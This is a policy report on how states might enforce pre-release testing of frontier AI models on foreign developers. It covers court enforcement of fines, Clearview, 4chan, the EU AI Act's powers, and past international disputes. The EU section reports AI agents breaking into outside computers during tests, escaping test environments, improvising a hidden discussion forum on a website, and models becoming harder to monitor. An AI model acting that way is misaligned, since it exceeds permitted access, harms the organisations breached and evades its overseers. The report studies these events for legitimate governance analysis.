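If a developer doesn't pay a market state's fine, the state cannot simply ask a court in California to collect it. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and courts in many countries still follow this principle. A fine is an exercise of government power, so a court that collected one for a foreign government would be helping that government exercise its power on the court's own territory.

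Courts are more willing to enforce judgments that compensate someone. Most American states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude taxes, fines and penalties. A liability rule therefore has an advantage over the other two wordings. An Australian hospital that won damages against OpenAI at home might be able to collect them in California, while an Australian regulator that fined OpenAI for skipping a test probably could not collect the fine there.

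Treaties have not closed this gap. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments covers civil and commercial matters but excludes administrative ones, and the law firm Katten considers this exclusion an obstacle to collecting British regulatory fines abroad. States can agree to collect one another's fines, as EU members already do for some financial penalties. If a coalition did the same, a member state could collect fines imposed by any other member from a developer's bank account in its territory. The coalition would still need the home state's help to collect from a US developer's account in New York.

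Even when a state cannot reach a foreign developer's money, it can still put some pressure on the developer's executives. Katten points out that executives who face criminal penalties under British law could be arrested if they travel to Britain.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service, which it sells mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed the original order. Clearview has said that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. It is not known to have paid any of the fines. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the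 company and its managers.

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the fine the following year on the ground that the company served foreign police and security agencies, whose activities lay outside British data protection law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and ruled for the regulator. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026.

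In the Court of Appeal, Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, which is one of the grounds on which the law can apply to a foreign company. It also warned that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, a campaign group, told the court that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The outcome could matter for testing rules too, because a frontier developer that supplied the American military might claim a similar exemption. Even if the regulator wins completely, it will still have to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York.

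Canadian courts have had less doubt that their law applies. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld an order telling Clearview to stop collecting images of the province's residents and delete those it had. *Beyond BC* (Borden Ladner Gervais, 2026) explains that the collection itself was likely to create a "real and substantial connection" with the province, even though Clearview had stopped doing business there.

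Clearview told the Canadian court that it could not separate British Columbians' faces from the rest. The judge replied that the company had already blocked searches for residents of Illinois after a lawsuit there, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. The technical problem was presumably similar in both places, but in the Illinois case American courts could take Clearview's money if it refused.

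### 4chan and Ofcom

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to websites with enough links to the country, wherever the company is based. In August 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, threatened the American forum 4chan with a £20,000 fine for ignoring its requests for information, and it imposed penalties that October, according to Katten. The following March it fined the site another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*.

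Ofcom also threatened daily penalties. Based on the rates and dates in Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026), these would have totalled less than £50,000 before they stopped on 1 June. 4chan's lawyer replied with a cartoon of a hamster. When Ofcom asked for the money again, he sent another, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

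4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. They complained, among other things, that it had emailed its demands instead of using the legal assistance treaty between Britain and the United States. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom has a foreign state's immunity from such lawsuits (Curcio 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword" instead of a shield, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

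The forums say they have "no presence, infrastructure, or operations abroad", so Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect a penalty. The judge also said that such a court could refuse to enforce a judgment that violated the US Constitution or imposed a punishment. 4chan's lawyer quotes these remarks approvingly in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), but they were not needed for the decision and do not bind later judges. A fine for refusing an AI test might raise fewer free-speech problems than Ofcom's rules do, but the objection to collecting foreign penalties would still apply.

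Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that the regulator would not recover every fine, particularly if foreign courts got in its way. Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, and he has a point about the fines. Ofcom had fined 11 services and only two had paid, although one of the other fines was under appeal and another was not yet overdue.

The effect on the services themselves was much greater. Of the nine that had not paid, two had introduced age checks and four had blocked British visitors, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Dawes said only three of the 11 were still available in Britain without having reduced the risks. These are the regulator's own figures, and other pressures may have contributed to the changes. Still, a testing coalition would care more about such changes than about the fines.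 A developer could obey a rule against offering an untested model in Norway by blocking Norwegian users, without having the model tested.

Ofcom can also ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to stop serving it. Byrne writes that the British may try to block 4chan and accepts that Britain "has the sovereign right to do that", but he objects to American companies having to help. He and the *Lotus* judges agree on this point.

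### A developer with offices and customers

Clearview and 4chan could ignore foreign regulators because they had almost nothing to lose abroad. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warned that a victory for 4chan could create a two-tier system in which British law applied to large platforms but not to small foreign ones with weak links to Britain. 4chan lost its case, but enforcement has produced a similar two-tier system.

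Meta, TikTok and X objected to Ofcom's demands for data on harmful content, but they took their challenge to the High Court in London. They lost on 30 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and all three companies have business in Britain to protect.

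According to The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the judges let Ofcom decide what information it needs, as long as its decision is rational. They would consider whether a demand was proportionate, but did not accept general complaints about cost without evidence of the extra burden. An AI regulator with a similar power could demand a developer's own test results and safety documents.

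OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like Meta than like 4chan, because they have offices in London and Dublin and sell to businesses across Europe. A court can seize money in a local bank account and order a local subsidiary to produce documents. A government can also regulate the customers, for example by forbidding banks to use an untested model. The developer might then have to arrange a test to keep its contracts, even if the law did not apply to it directly. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes similar pressure on African companies, whose European customers may ask for evidence of testing and security before buying.

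China's DeepSeek is an intermediate case, with many foreign users but no known offices in Europe. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian stores of Apple and Google, which do have offices and assets in Italy. The United States also applied pressure through companies within its reach. Its 2024 law on TikTok set penalties for American app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app unless its Chinese owner sold it.

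OpenAI's London office does not give a British regulator access to the model. The parameters may be on servers in Texas, and the engineers who could prepare a version with reduced safeguards may be in San Francisco. A court could fine OpenAI every day until it cooperated, but the company could still close the office and leave Britain.

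## What can the European Union already demand of foreign developers?

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing example of the rule a coalition would want. It imposes the same duties in 27 countries on any company that offers a general-purpose model there, and neither the United States nor China agreed to it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a foreign developer's documents, examine its model, restrict the model's sale in Europe and fine the company. But the Act does not require a government test before release, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model the developer has not yet released.

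### Who comes under the Act

*Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the Act to companies that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based. A company does this when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether or not customers pay. OpenAI comes under the Act when it sells access to a firm in Madrid, even if all its engineers are in San Francisco. The Act therefore relies on the EU's power over its own territory and imposes no duty on the American government.

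A single body, the Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models in every member state. A new coalition would lack this advantage. Norway, Kenya and Singapore would have to set up a joint regulator or coordinate three separate ones.

A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market (the rule is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has someone in Europe to write to, whereas Britain's Ofcom had to email its demands to 4chan in the United States. But a company that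 ignored the Act would not appoint a representative, and the representative does not have to pay the developer's fines.

### What the developer must do

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An open licence does not exempt such a model, which matters for Chinese developers that publish their models' parameters.

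The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but does not have to wait for an answer. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends.

Article 55 then requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
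- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act makes the developer responsible for testing. One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law but create no duties) adds that the evaluations should take place in particular before the first release, and that outside testers may carry them out "as appropriate". A developer could use its own staff and still comply with article 55. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies a more detailed way to show that they comply.

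These duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's simplest power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, is to demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The developer or its representative must supply this material.

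The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, but only if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A typical reason for such an investigation would be a formal warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

The EU has specified the access that the Call for Control left vague. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to demand the model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that host it. They can also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, as Amodei has proposed. If necessary, the developer must switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The European Commission can appoint outside experts as evaluators after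 checking their links with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

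Articles 91 to 93 describe all these steps as requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* shows that the 7 percent ceiling often cited in news reports applies to banned uses of AI, not to these duties.

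Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU courts. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order it to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

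A developer might challenge the emergency power because the Commission created it in a regulation that was supposed to settle procedural details, whereas EU legislators wrote the equivalent power over social media platforms into the Digital Services Act. The Commission could answer that article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the new rule only specifies when it may do so.

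According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model. An inspection in the United States would still need American consent. To examine the model itself, the Commission depends on the developer to give it access, and can penalize a developer that doesn't.

### No government test before release

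No provision on general-purpose models requires a developer to submit a model to a government for testing, or to obtain approval, before releasing it. When the EU's powers over these models took effect, some reports gave the impression that it could now test models before launch. For example, the summary of *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) misleadingly stated that the Commission "can evaluate models before release".

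The Commission's power to evaluate a model is also hard to use before launch. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. The Commission may therefore be unable to evaluate a new model under article 92 until its release. Some internal uses are exceptions, and a developer can always volunteer.

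A stronger rule could follow EU merger law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Commission and wait for clearance before completing the deal. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission of a powerful model but may release it the next day. If the model proves dangerous, the Commission can have it withdrawn from the European market. By then, users may have relied on it for weeks, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model.

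The Act requires checks on high-risk AI systems before sale. Sometimes an outside body has to carry them out, for example when AI forms part of certain medical devices. These checks concern particular products and uses, not the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security.

The threat of withdrawal may still persuade a developer to cooperate early. A company that expects questions after launch has a reason to show the AI Office its results beforehand, and the Act provides for informal talks about a developer's testing and safeguards. But the company can refuse an early test without breaking the law. A coalition that wanted the Call's "mandatory pre-deployment testing" could copy most of the AI Act, but it would have to add the test and a waiting period.

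### Claude Mythos Preview

The Commission's dealings with Anthropic in spring 2026 showed how little it could do without a developer's cooperation. Anthropic gave only selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed governments. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had no access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

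OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states about making defensive tools more widely available, according to KFGO. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the offer and called such access "an ideal outcome" for the talks with Anthropic too. He would not say whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

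Britain had no law requiring Anthropic to submit the model, and the EU had a law it could not yet enforce. The Commission's powers to demand access and impose fines were due to begin only in August, so the episode does not show that those powers failed. Even with those powers, the Commission would have had to establish that Anthropic had placed Mythos on the Union market. Supplying it to a single European partner might have been enough, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers.

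The British institute also had the advantage of having tested Anthropic's models since 2024, so the company knew its staff and methods. The Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, its digital department or the EU's cybersecurity agency should receive OpenAI's model. When journalists asked how the Commission would stop a dangerous model from leaking, Regnier gave no details. A developer might reasonably hesitate to share its most dangerous model until it knows who will hold the model and how securely. A coalition would have to settle these questions before it could make much use of a legal right to access.

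### The first information requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before the news became public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

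They did so later that month, although accounts differ on the date. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests, so the date Mondaq gives, 29 August, is too late for the first ones.

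According to Mondaq, the Commission questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. Mondaq also reported that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab 48 (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among those that received requests. The Commission has therefore used the Act to question developers in both of the main home states, though it has not published the recipients' names.

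The Commission can easily send a letter, but the reply may contain only what the developer chooses to disclose. The duty to report incidents also depends on the developer's disclosure. In September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report with the AI Office. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

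OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face break-in but not another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading its duty to report serious incidents narrowly. The law makes a narrow reading easy because its definition of a serious incident centres on outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A case in which an agent enters a server and changes almost nothing may not qualify, however worrying the agent's behaviour is.

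The AI Office has sources of information besides developers' own reports. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about breaches of articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. These channels are most useful for problems that employees or customers can see, but the RubyGems case came from people who were neither employees nor customers.

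### Does the Act cover models in internal use?

In October the Commission's questions led to a dispute over how far the Act applies inside a developer's laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and asked whether the Act covered models that escape from testing. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

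Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The text supports this reading well. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. He thought the law's drafters never imagined such escapes.

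A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The break-in there affected European customers.

That comparison supports changing the law more than it supports reading it this way. Even if international law lets the EU regulate a break-in because of its effects in Europe, EU law covers the break-in only if legislators have used that power. Their rules for general-purpose models apply when a model is offered on the Union market, and a break-in does not count as an offer.

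The Commission has stronger arguments in the Act itself. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its release, which would be odd if development lay wholly outside the Act. The exclusion in article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on the open internet is operating outside the laboratory. Scannell's side could reply that article 55 applies only once a model comes under the Act, and that real-world testing means a planned trial, not an accident.

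One of the recitals partly supports each side. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used purely for research and development before release (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). It requires full compliance once such a model reaches the market.

Much depends on which model the developer was testing. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run and treat the developer's later work on it as part of the same model, according to PPC Land. If OpenAI had already released a model in Europe and was testing a modified version in San Francisco, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties continued during the test. The argument is weaker for a new model that nobody outside the company has used. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them,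 according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats an unreleased model as covered if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that checks European customers' accounts for fraud might meet this test. A model that only helps researchers design its successor probably would not, however capable it was.

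| Situation | Does the AI Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| The developer offers the model to users in the EU | Yes |
| The developer tests a new version of a model already on the EU market | Probably, on the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle |
| An unreleased model does work essential to a service for others | Yes, according to the Commission |
| An unreleased model stays inside a test environment | No, and the Commission says it will not enforce |
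| An unreleased model escapes from a test and affects the EU | Disputed |

For an unreleased model that escapes from a test, Scannell's reading seems closer to the text, but it produces an awkward result. If the agent in the Medicare case had entered a Spanish health portal instead, the AI Act might not have applied, yet it would have covered the same model as soon as the company sold access to one customer in Madrid. Spanish law against computer intrusion could still have applied, but it would not have required anyone to examine the model.

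Only the EU courts can settle the question, and neither company is known to have brought a case. OpenAI's formal report on Hugging Face suggests that OpenAI saw some advantage in treating the Act as applicable, or at least in not disputing it. A company threatened with a large fine might be less willing to do either.

### Further questions in November

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for further details about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission may evaluate a model itself, at least where the Act clearly covers that model.

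In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support such a step. They asked for enforcement up to and including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

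Meanwhile, Virkkunen was seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

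## What happened when home states rejected rules aimed at their companies?

Nobody yet knows how the United States or China would respond if the EU fined one of their developers under the AI Act, but older disputes give some idea. The EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions, a large group of countries tried to tax the lightly taxed profits of foreign companies, and a United Nations agency tried to put a price on emissions from ships. Earlier, negotiators tried to set up inspections of laboratories that could make biological weapons. The United States opposed all four plans, and China also opposed the airline charge. None of the rules is in force today in the form its supporters planned. What survives is mostly rules that a country can apply to activity on its own territory.

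### The EU's carbon charge on foreign airlines

From 1 January 2012, the EU required airlines to hand over allowances (permits to emit carbon dioxide) for every flight that landed at or took off from an EU airport. It gave airlines most of the allowances free and made them buy the rest. The requirement covered the whole journey, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London, which was then in the EU, needed allowances for the fuel it burned over Canada and the Atlantic as well as Britain.

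American airlines and their trade association challenged the charge in an English court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Court ruled against them in December 2011, in *Air Transport Association of America and Others*. It reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is on EU territory and therefore fully subject to EU law. The scheme covers an airline only if it chooses to fly a commercial route to or from such an airport, not if its aircraft merely cross European airspace. The judges found that the EU may make its environmental standards a condition of doing business on its territory, and that calculating the charge from the entire flight did not breach other states' sovereignty.

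A coalition could cite the ruling to defend a rule that makes sales in Norway depend on tests during a model's development, but it would offer less support than it appears to. The airlines relied partly on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which every EU member state has joined. The Court of Justice did not test the charge against that treaty, because the EU is not a party and had not taken over all of its members' powers in the field. The Court looked only for obvious errors when it applied unwritten international law. Norway, Kenya and Singapore are bound by the treaties they have signed, so they could not avoid them in this way. The Court is also the EU's own, and foreign governments had never agreed to let it settle their complaint.

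Those governments objected that Europe was taxing flights that took place mostly outside Europe, and that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, should handle airline emissions. The U.S. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Law Prohibits Unfair EU Taxation of U.S. Aviation* (2012) condemned the EU's "go-it-alone attempt to impose emissions taxes".

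The US Congress then passed a law that could have made compliance illegal. The *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) requires the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines from taking part in the scheme if he finds that a ban would be in the public interest. He must first hold a public hearing and consider the effects on consumers, airlines and foreign relations. Officials must also protect the airlines from the scheme's costs, but may not use public money to pay the airlines' charges or fines.

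When the House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill, the Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. House bill to thwart European anti-pollution law for aviation* (2011) warned that a ban would force airlines to stop flying to Europe or break European law. The final version left the decision on a ban to the secretary, who is not known to have ever imposed one.

China instead put pressure on Airbus, a European company that had nothing to do with the carbon charge but mattered a great deal to some of the governments behind it. In February 2012, China's aviation regulator forbade Chinese airlines to join the scheme without the government's permission. The following month, Airbus's parent company said China was holding up orders for long-haul jets worth billions of dollars. Airbus and several large European airlines then wrote to the British, French, German and Spanish leaders, warning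 that the dispute threatened jobs.

In November 2012, less than 11 months after winning in court, the European Commission proposed a one-year suspension of the charge on flights into and out of Europe. President Barack Obama signed the American law two weeks later anyway, as the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The "European Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act"* (2012) records. The EU later extended the suspension several times, most recently to the end of 2026. The charge still applies to flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines.

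The Commission presented the suspension as a chance for ICAO to agree on a worldwide scheme, and ICAO did so in 2016. Under that scheme, airlines pay to offset only the emissions above a baseline, and until 2027 countries could choose whether to take part. This is much weaker than what the EU wanted, but without the EU's charge there might have been no scheme. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution* described the charge as the only thing that had moved ICAO to serious discussions "after 15 years of inaction". The group supported the charge, so it was not neutral, but the timing is consistent with its claim.

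### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax in each country where they earn profits. The Biden administration was among the plan's strongest supporters, but Congress never changed American law to match it.

The designers expected some countries to stay out, so they gave several governments a chance to collect the missing tax. The country where a company earns the profit can collect the tax first. If that country does not, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries collect it from the company's subsidiaries there.

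Suppose an American company earns $1 billion in the United States and, because of tax credits, pays only 10 percent tax on it. Leaving aside some deductions, the shortfall from the 15 percent minimum is 5 percent, or $50 million. Countries that apply the rule divide this sum according to how many employees and how much physical property the company has in each. If Germany's share were 40 percent, it would collect $20 million from the company's German subsidiary.

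The legal basis resembles that of the airline charge. Germany taxes a company in Germany but calculates the amount from profits earned in America. Supporters of the rule considered this an ordinary use of a country's power to tax local companies, while critics thought Germany was overruling a tax credit that Congress had chosen to give.

Most EU countries and Britain began to apply the rule in 2025. A temporary exemption protected profits in a parent company's home country if the normal tax rate there was at least 20 percent, as it is in the United States. Because the exemption was due to expire, American companies' domestic profits would have been exposed to the rule from 2026.

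Donald Trump rejected the agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He declared in a memorandum that it had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress acted, and he told the Treasury to prepare measures against countries with taxes that reached American companies' income in this way. In May the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included such a measure, section 899. For investors and companies from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule, it would have raised American taxes by 5 percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 20. The threat could also have hurt the United States, because foreigners might have moved their money elsewhere. Many banks and companies lobbied against it.

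The other G7 governments settled before the bill became law. On 28 June 2025 the group announced its support for a "side-by-side" system that would exempt companies with American parents from both the undertaxed profits rule and the parent-country tax. Congress dropped section 899. In January 2026 the wider group, by then 147 countries and territories, adopted the arrangement. It treats the United States' own minimum tax on foreign earnings as an adequate substitute, although the American tax has a lower rate and is calculated differently.

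Nobody had established that the undertaxed profits rule was unlawful. A business group had challenged it in Belgium, and the constitutional court there referred the question to the European Court of Justice in July 2025, but by then the G7 had agreed on the exemption.

A country may still collect the minimum tax on profits earned within its own borders. Ireland, for example, tops up the tax on an American subsidiary's Irish profits to 15 percent. Many countries had adopted such a domestic tax because another government would otherwise have collected the money. The exemption has weakened that incentive for American companies, so it could gradually erode the part of the agreement that survived.

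The dispute also shows that a government's support may mean little if its successor disagrees. A coalition that persuaded one American president to endorse testing would still need Congress to pass a law requiring it, and a later Congress could repeal that law.

### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drafted its Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases that ships emit per unit of energy they use, and tighten that limit over time. Ships that exceeded the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026).

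Supporters of the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework had a stronger legal route than the EU or the tax negotiators. They planned to add it to an existing treaty on pollution from ships, which a two-thirds majority of its parties can amend. An amendment then takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. A country can exempt itself by objecting, but its ships still have to use other countries' ports. Bhatt explains in *US rejects adoption of IMO's Net-Zero Framework* that inspectors in those ports apply the same standards to every ship, so they could have enforced the framework even against ships from countries that had rejected it.

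The United States walked out of the April talks, and the remaining countries approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to the National Law Review's *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"* (2025). That was 80 percent of the votes cast, well above the two-thirds that formal adoption would require in October.

In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues called the framework a global carbon tax in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, and argued that it would help China by requiring expensive fuels. Few of the world's merchant ships sail under the American flag, so the United States was objecting mainly as a large importer and oil producer. The comparison with OpenAI's home state is therefore weaker than in the tax dispute, but the case is still useful because of what the American government did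 to other countries.

A week before the October meeting, the United States listed penalties it might impose on any country that voted for the framework. According to the National Law Review, these included barring that country's ships from American ports or charging them extra fees, restricting visas for their crews, and sanctioning officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies". The threats targeted the governments casting votes, since the framework did not yet apply to anyone.

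The supporters lost their majority on 17 October 2025, when Saudi Arabia's proposal to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority, won by 57 votes to 49. China, which had backed a carbon price in April, voted for the delay, and Japan and South Korea abstained, according to Marine Link. Lloyd's List reports 21 abstentions, including two EU members with large shipping industries, Greece and Cyprus. The other EU countries voted against the delay.

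The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization* (2025) attributes this outcome to the American government. Its threats probably mattered, since several countries changed their position within six months. But delegations also disagreed about whether the amendment should take effect automatically or only for countries that expressly accepted it, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* also found weaknesses in the plan itself, including its enforcement and how it divided costs.

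The American government increased its demands in March 2026, telling the IMO that any replacement must contain no carbon tax or fund and that regional schemes such as the EU's must end, according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). After the next round of talks, Arsenio Dominguez, the agency's secretary-general, told delegates that the negotiations had recovered but they still had to rebuild trust, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). In the State Department's more triumphant account of the same meeting, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, Pigott (2026) claimed that an American-led coalition had forced the agency to consider alternatives without the tax.

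Support for a carbon price had not disappeared. In September, observers of the closed talks thought at least two-thirds of countries favoured a central system for collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). If they were right, supporters may have had the votes to adopt the framework. But a government that supports a carbon price in closed talks may still be unwilling to risk American penalties by voting for one.

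When countries met again in London from 30 November to 4 December, they did not vote. Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable because the IMO depends on governments to inspect ships and certify fuels. But his approach gives a determined minority something close to a veto, which the treaty does not provide.

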